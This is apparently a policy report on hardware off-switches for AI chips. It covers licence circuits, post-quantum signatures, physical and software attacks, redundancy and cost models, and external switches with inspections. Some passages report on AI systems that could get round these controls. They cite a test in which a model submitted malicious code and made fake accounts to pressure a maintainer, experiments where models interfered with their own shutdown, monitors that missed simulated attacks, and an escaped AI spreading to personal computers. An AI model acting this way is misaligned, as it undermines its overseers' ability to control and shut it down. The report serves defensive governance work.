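The first two schemes are NIST standards. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would take vastly more computing than earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. It would also need a large quantum computer. The group expects others to improve the attack, but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten ML-DSA in practice.

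This makes a licence checker harder to design. The 64-byte signatures that would keep a licence simple come from the 256-bit elliptic-curve schemes that Valsorda distrusts. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes, and its public key is 2,592 bytes, compared with 32 for Ed25519. ML-DSA signatures also have a fixed length, so the chip could keep a rigid message format. But the checking circuit would almost certainly be larger, and Ansari already considers Petrie's transistor allowance tight.

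The age of the chips matters too. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* notes that signature keys tend to be used longer than encryption keys and are harder to replace. A key wired into a circuit is an extreme case. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) says the December episode has made the ability to change algorithms the real measure of readiness, and a fixed circuit cannot change its algorithm.

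The Cryptography Incident Review Group also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, which a fixed circuit can do. If the chip requires a licence to have valid signatures under two schemes, an attacker has to break both, whereas if it accepts either signature, the attacker has to break only the weaker scheme. Requiring both also means that the authority never has to order the chip to stop accepting a broken scheme, an order the owner could block. Petrie's mixture of blocks could have a similar effect, as long as no single scheme controls so many blocks that breaking it frees most of the chip.

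### What still takes hands

An AI system cannot attach a circuit board to a memory slot or solder a wire. This would hinder some of the published attacks much more than others.

| What the attack needed | Examples | An AI system without human help |
|---|---|---|
| A network connection, or only a public key | Intel's 2017 login flaw, AMI's BMC flaw, ROCA | Could attempt it |
| Control of the server's software | Sinkclose, Plundervolt, SKYFALL | Could attempt it only with that control |
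| A radio transmitter near the device | Weinmann's phone attacks, 5Ghoul | Would need access to such equipment |
| Hands on the machine | WireTap, DDRop, faulTPM, checkm8 | Could not do it |
| A laboratory that can edit a chip's circuits | The state attacks that Ansari describes | Could not do it |

Most of the attacks that defeated the strongest locks, such as the Xbox One's, were physical. A well-made switch in a guarded building is therefore safer against an AI system with no human allies than against the building's owner, who can reach the hardware. An attack by such a system is also the one case in which the owner and the authority are likely to be on the same side, since a company that has lost control of its own model wants the switch to work.

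That advantage weakens when software can do what previously required physical access, which has happened before. Plundervolt disturbed a processor's voltage through software alone, and AMD has reported a problem, related to the one in DDRop, that can be exploited without added hardware. Designers could better protect the licence circuit by giving it its own power supply and clock, neither of which software can control.

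An AI system might also gain physical access by deceiving or paying one of the technicians who handle data-centre hardware every day. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that an Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, and the institute says that no harm resulted. Other researchers have published experiments in which some models interfered with their own shutdown. None of this shows that a model could recruit a technician, but it would be unwise to assume that physical access will always be out of reach.

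An owner who uses AI as a tool does not face this limit, because the AI can work out what to do and the owner's staff can do it. The physical work is still hard, but the shortage of people who understand it is much less of an obstacle.

### Whether anyone would notice

An authority cannot see a person attacking a chip in a private laboratory. An AI system running on its operator's servers is easier to watch, because the operator can record its commands and have another model read its written reasoning. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement after it knew the details of the attack.

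In tests of such monitoring, however, Anthropic's monitors missed many simulated attacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitors and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Anthropic has repaired only some of these weaknesses. Researchers do not yet know whether people can stop an AI system designed to evade them.

Monitoring by the operator does not help if the operator is trying to escape the licence. The operator could run the search for a flaw on any computers it controls, including ones the authority does not know about, and might finish before anyone touched a licensed chip.

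### What defenders gain

Chip designers can use the same tools, and they have the design files. Hasan and colleagues tested an automated AI workflow on part of an open-source Nvidia AI accelerator, the module that receives configuration commands for the rest of the chip. The workflow listed what needed protection, described a threat, planned tests and ran them in simulation.

The module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The researchers saw 30 of them reach other parts of the chip, and the remaining one went to an unused address. The missing check may not be a flaw in a finished product, because another part of the system may block untrusted senders. But the workflow found the gap and suggested where to add a check, when the repair would still mean editing a file. Hasan and colleagues note that problems cost far more to fix once the chip exists.

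They also warn that AI models hallucinate, so engineers have to test the output by simulation or formal proof. Formal proof is probably more valuable for an off-switch because it can cover every possible input, while a simulation covers only the inputs somebody tried. A simple program checks each step of the proof, so the AI that wrote it doesn't have to be reliable. Writing such proofs has traditionally taken specialists a lot of time, and AI could make them practical for a circuit as small as a licence checker.

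Someone still has to specify correctly what the proof should establish. Proving only that the circuit rejects invalid signatures leaves open whether an owner can reset the usage allowance. A proof about a circuit's logic also assumes that the circuit behaves as designed, which AMD's boot ROM did not when researchers disturbed its voltage. It also assumes that the signature scheme is sound, which the December announcement has put in doubt for several schemes.

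Repair is the third possible gain, and the evidence on it from late 2026 is mixed. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Attackers can no longer use those flaws, but experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems, and they thought this was behind some of that month's outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) also describes companies causing new faults as they rush to patch flaws that AI has found. If AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, an authority that relied on CNAS's forced updates would have to issue them often, and a faulty one could halt every licensed data centre at once.

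People are also slower at checking results than AI is at producing them. Mythos Preview found its attack on AES in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. This delay hurts defenders more than attackers, because a manufacturer has to investigate every plausible report, including false ones, before it changes a product. An attacker can try each idea on a chip and keep the one that works.

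### Who gains more when the hardware cannot change

Attackers and defenders can both keep searching software for flaws, and defenders can remove any they find first. But defenders can remove flaws from a fixed circuit only before it is manufactured. A flaw that anyone finds later can help attackers, and the manufacturer can at best block the route to it or correct the next generation.

The attackers also get better tools with time. Suppose a manufacturer finishes a licence circuit at the end of 2027, sells chips containing it for two years, and the last of those chips stay useful for another four. Attackers could still be searching for flaws at the end of 2033, with models six years newer than any the designers had used. Anthropic says that in one year its models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. If the best model of 2027 found no flaws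 in the circuit, that would be only weak evidence that a model of 2033 would find none.

If a correct proof shows that a circuit accepts only valid signatures, even a more capable model cannot find an input that makes the circuit accept an invalid one. It would have to attack something the proof assumed, such as the security of the signature scheme or how the chip responds to a change in voltage. AI therefore favours the defenders of a fixed circuit if the circuit is small enough to prove correct and they complete the proof before manufacture. It favours attackers if the licence check is spread across a large body of firmware, or if the designers rely on having searched for flaws and found none.

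Restrictions on the strongest models could give defenders more time. Anthropic and OpenAI have limited access to their cryptographic findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks. They also note that laboratories outside the United States do such research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A six-month lead would be enough for the two companies to replace most of the vulnerable cryptography on their own servers, but it would not help the owner of a chip with one of those schemes wired into it.

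## How each off-switch design fares against the record

A designer could put the licence check in the chip's existing firmware, in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure, or in thousands of small blocks across the chip. Governments could also leave the chip unchanged, control its power and network from outside, and send inspectors to make sure it stays off. These designs depend on different parts, so they are vulnerable to different kinds of attack.

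*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) worked out the firmware version. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compared how ready governments are to use on-chip mechanisms, data-centre controls and inspections. Designers or published critics have named each weakness in the table, and the past cases in brackets involved a similar failure.

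| Design | Weaknesses and past cases | Proposed defence | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence enforced by existing firmware | Old signed firmware with a flaw (Intel's Management Engine); a voltage disturbance during the signature check (faulTPM); an insider who signs altered firmware (Nvidia released its mining driver by accident) | Secure boot, rollback protection, inspections | Petrie proposed outside attacks and a bounty, but reported no tests |
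| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | A firmware flaw that works on every device (Management Engine); physical tampering (DDRop, reading a TPM's wires) | Tamper sensors that wipe keys or disable the chip, a simple public design, several processors that vote | Certified enclosures exist for small processors, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had built this design or tested it against physical attack |
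| Thousands of blocks in the chip | Voltage disturbance (faulTPM, Xbox One); weak cryptography (ROCA, HAWK) | Many separate circuits, random timing, several kinds of block | Not built or physically attacked either, according to Ansari |
| External power or network cut with inspection | Hidden or diverted chips (smuggling into China); defeated seals (some Cold War seals) | Chip registers, cameras, random visits, inspectors who stay on site | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods, but AI data centres would be new to them |

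### A quick lock with old parts

The main attraction of the firmware design is that it could be built quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He expected the work to be simpler than building Nvidia's mining limit. The design needs a chip that verifies its firmware, blocks older versions and has some memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 meets all three requirements.

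But the designer can use only what the existing chip contains. To stop an owner from using a licence twice, the chip must record which licences it has already accepted. The safest place for that record is a set of fuses that nobody can restore, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life needs licences that last 18 days on average. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, about six days of work at two billion cycles a second. A chip in constant use would use up 100 of these licences in 19 months. The chip could instead send a fresh random number with each request, as the later security blocks do, but Petrie notes that this makes the system more complex.

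Owners could also save up licences and keep running their chips after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes making each chip attest that it has used its old licences before it gets more. The authority would then rely on attestation, which researchers have repeatedly forged on server processors.

The firmware design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so an update could replace both the key and the signature scheme if AI companies' undisclosed discoveries turn out to break the scheme. This is an advantage over a block with the key wired into it, which could not be updated. But an owner who could forge licences would have no reason to install the update, and the same mathematical weakness might also let the owner forge the manufacturer's signature on the firmware itself.

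Ansari considers reusing existing parts the weakest approach against a hostile owner. The H100 already has counters that could serve as a meter, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and keep enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware licences as an addition to export controls. It says the licences are meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to achieve perfect security. A lock that failed on one smuggled chip in ten would still achieve most of that reduction, as long as the failures were unrelated.

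### When a thousand blocks fail together

The thousands of blocks in Petrie's later design are useful only to the extent that they fail separately. Suppose an attacker has to defeat all *N* blocks. Let *p* be the chance of defeating any one block by itself, and *q* the chance that the blocks share a flaw that defeats them all at once. The attacker's chance of unlocking the chip is then:

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᴺ

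Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for these blocks, so these numbers are illustrative. If a chip has 1,000 very weak blocks, each of which the attacker can defeat 90% of the time, the chance of defeating all of them separately is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw, the attacker's overall chance is 5%. Using 10,000 blocks, or making each block much stronger against separate attacks, would leave it at 5%.

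The calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat every block. Petrie says this in one place, but in another he says that the attacker would have to disable the majority. If a majority is enough, an attacker would almost certainly succeed against blocks this weak, since they would expect to defeat about 900 of the 1,000. Redundancy would then help only when each block stops the attacker more than half the time. With *p* at 0.4, for example, the chance of defeating more than 500 blocks is less than one in a billion.

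A designer therefore has to either show that even a few working blocks make a chip useless or make every block reasonably strong. The first option depends partly on layout, because an attacker might rewrite the AI workload to use only parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie would have auditors check that every route through the chip passes several blocks.

Using different kinds of block lowers *q*. Suppose a chip has three kinds in equal numbers, and each kind has a 10% chance of containing a flaw shared by all its copies. If the flaws are independent and the attacker needs to break all three kinds, the chance of success falls from 10% to 0.1³, or 0.1%. If breaking two kinds frees enough of the chip, the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If each of flexHEG's three guarantee processors had a 10% chance of being compromised, the same figure would apply, because an attacker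 needs two votes.

All the blocks may still depend on a shared part outside them, such as the authority's signing keys. If that part has a 2% chance of failing, the attacker's chance of success is at least 2%, however many kinds of block the chip contains. Some of Petrie's blocks would also need a high-voltage source to record each licence. Several blocks would probably share that source, and Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable it.

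Giving each block a different physical layout would make it harder to repeat a circuit edit across blocks. But layouts made from the same logical design will all contain any mistake in that design. Even separate teams may make the same mistake, as the developers of coreboot and UEFI firmware did.

Sealed enclosures can have a shared weakness too. Even if each enclosure's physical variations supply a different key for decrypting the AI chip's firmware, the decrypted firmware may be the same on every device. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

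Adding blocks for security also adds chances to stop a lawful user by mistake when a fault in any one block can halt the chip. If a chip has 10,000 such blocks, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing that way in a year, about 1% of chips will stop each year. An owner with 100,000 chips would lose the use of about 1,000. Petrie expects ordinary chip-design methods to keep this risk down.

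### The price of the second chip

The main attacker Petrie considers has $1 billion and could spend up to $100,000 on unlocking each of 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, a 2023 figure that may not reflect what an AI chip costs now. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 new chips, so an attacker who could buy them legally would have no reason to spend the money on unlocking 10,000.

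An attacker under export controls may not have that choice. It would compare the cost of unlocking a chip with the price of a smuggled one, or with the value of computing it could not otherwise get. Either could be well above the list price. Petrie's more ambitious case is a state that openly tries to unlock its chips, and a state might pay more than any commercial buyer.

Dividing the budget by the number of chips also doesn't show how the attacker spends it. If finding a method costs *F*, applying it costs *m* per chip, and the attacker has *n* chips, the cost per chip is *F*/*n* + *m*. The table assumes, for illustration, that each method costs $20 million to find. The $250 for a voltage attack is the earlier estimate for technicians repeating faulTPM, and the figure for circuit editing is the amount that would use up the rest of the $1 billion.

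| Method | Work on each chip | Cost per chip for 10,000 | Cost per chip for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing circuits | $98,000 | $100,000 | $98,200 |
| Disturbing the voltage | $250 | $2,250 | $450 |
| Exploiting a flaw through software | Almost nothing | $2,000 | $200 |

A flaw that works on every chip invalidates the original calculation because the attacker pays to find it only once. Even if finding it cost the whole $1 billion, an owner of more than about 33,000 chips would pay less than $30,000 per chip, and an owner of 100,000 would pay $10,000 per chip. A buyer with only 500 smuggled chips could not afford the search, but might be able to buy the result from somebody who had done it.

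For designs that rely on physical barriers, the most useful number is therefore *m*, the cost of defeating each further device, and there is little evidence about it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but they find *m* hard to estimate. To measure it, testers would have to open several enclosures, perhaps ten, and record how much time and equipment the last one took and how many chips they destroyed in total. A contest that paid people to open a single enclosure would not provide this information.

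Spending on defence has so far been small compared with the attacker's imagined budget of $1 billion. According to Baker and colleagues, funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms expected to be announced in 2025. Together, these come to at most about 1.4% of the attacker's budget. Petrie and Aarne think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version of flexHEG. Their plan includes having outsiders attack both the enclosure and the processor to test them. It starts with a tamper-evident enclosure, because one that destroys the chip when tampered with would be harder to build.

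### Moving the switch outside the chip

An enclosure can be much larger than a chip. As an extreme example, Petrie and Aarne mention treating a whole data centre as the enclosure. Locked doors, cameras and inspectors would then replace the conductive mesh, and somebody could stop the chips by cutting the building's power.

The strongest argument for external equipment is that people can replace it without replacing the chips. If the chips had a flaw that nobody could repair, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figure. If each external switch controlled a rack of 72 chips, the number in one of Nvidia's current rack designs, four million chips would need about 56,000 switches. Replacing all of those switches because of a flaw would cost about $280 million at $5,000 each, though that price is only a guess.

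Baker and colleagues think external devices also avoid the worst of the AI chips' security problems, partly because their makers can put security ahead of computing speed. But they warn that specialised security hardware has a poor record too. Inspectors could take apart a few devices chosen at random without destroying anything as expensive as an AI chip.

An external switch also makes repairs easier, because staff could replace a faulty chip while inspectors or cameras watched. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Not every interruption requires a technician to open a machine, but a sealed enclosure would make some of these repairs much harder.

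Barnett and colleagues give periodic inspections and controls at the data-centre level their highest rating for technological readiness, which means they see no technical obstacle to using them. They give hardware-enabled mechanisms their lowest rating because these lack even working prototypes. The ratings do not measure how well either approach would resist a determined owner.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would require owners to switch off AI hardware whenever the treaty's technical body could not confidently rule out its use for prohibited work. Ongoing checks, by on-site inspectors or another approved method, would then verify that it stayed off. The draft compares this oversight to that of American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are present. If data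 centres followed the same rule, the chips would have to stop whenever no inspector was present, much as they would when a licence expired.

It is easier to check that a data centre is off than to check that it is doing only permitted work. Thousands of working AI chips use a great deal of power, and facilities already measure their consumption. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

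Researchers have since started to test such monitoring against deception. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses power readings from Nvidia's H200. Its data set of 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings covers 17 open AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Each recording lasts five seconds, whereas a dishonest owner might have months to vary the work on thousands of chips.

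### Someone has to control the site

An external switch works only while somebody other than the owner controls the building or can force the owner to obey. Otherwise, the owner can expel the inspectors and turn the power back on, or move the chips to a building without a switch. A chip with an expired licence should stay off in both cases. External switches are therefore weakest against smuggling, and smuggling is one of the main reasons to want a switch in the chip.

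Inspectors also have to find the data centres. Satellites can detect the heat of a large one, but Baker and colleagues note that an owner might build it underground or underwater. Training spread over many smaller sites would be even harder to find. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models.

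Inspections need a lot of staff, and occasional visits leave long periods unchecked. Ansari reports that the most demanding form of AI audit is not yet feasible. It would include short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

If an AI system escapes its operators' control, where it is running matters more than whether its owner is honest. Barnett and colleagues think a system confined to data centres would be fairly simple to shut down, but they are not sure anyone could stop one that had spread to large numbers of personal computers. The options they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Licences in data-centre chips would not help much once the system had spread, because the personal computers would not contain those chips.

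Governments could use external controls and chip licences together, so that an owner had to defeat both. But the two would not fail independently, because a state that expelled inspectors would also gain unlimited time alone with the chips, which most of the physical attacks on licences require. Short licences would give other governments a few days to respond before the chips stopped, perhaps longer if the state did not already have a way to unlock them.
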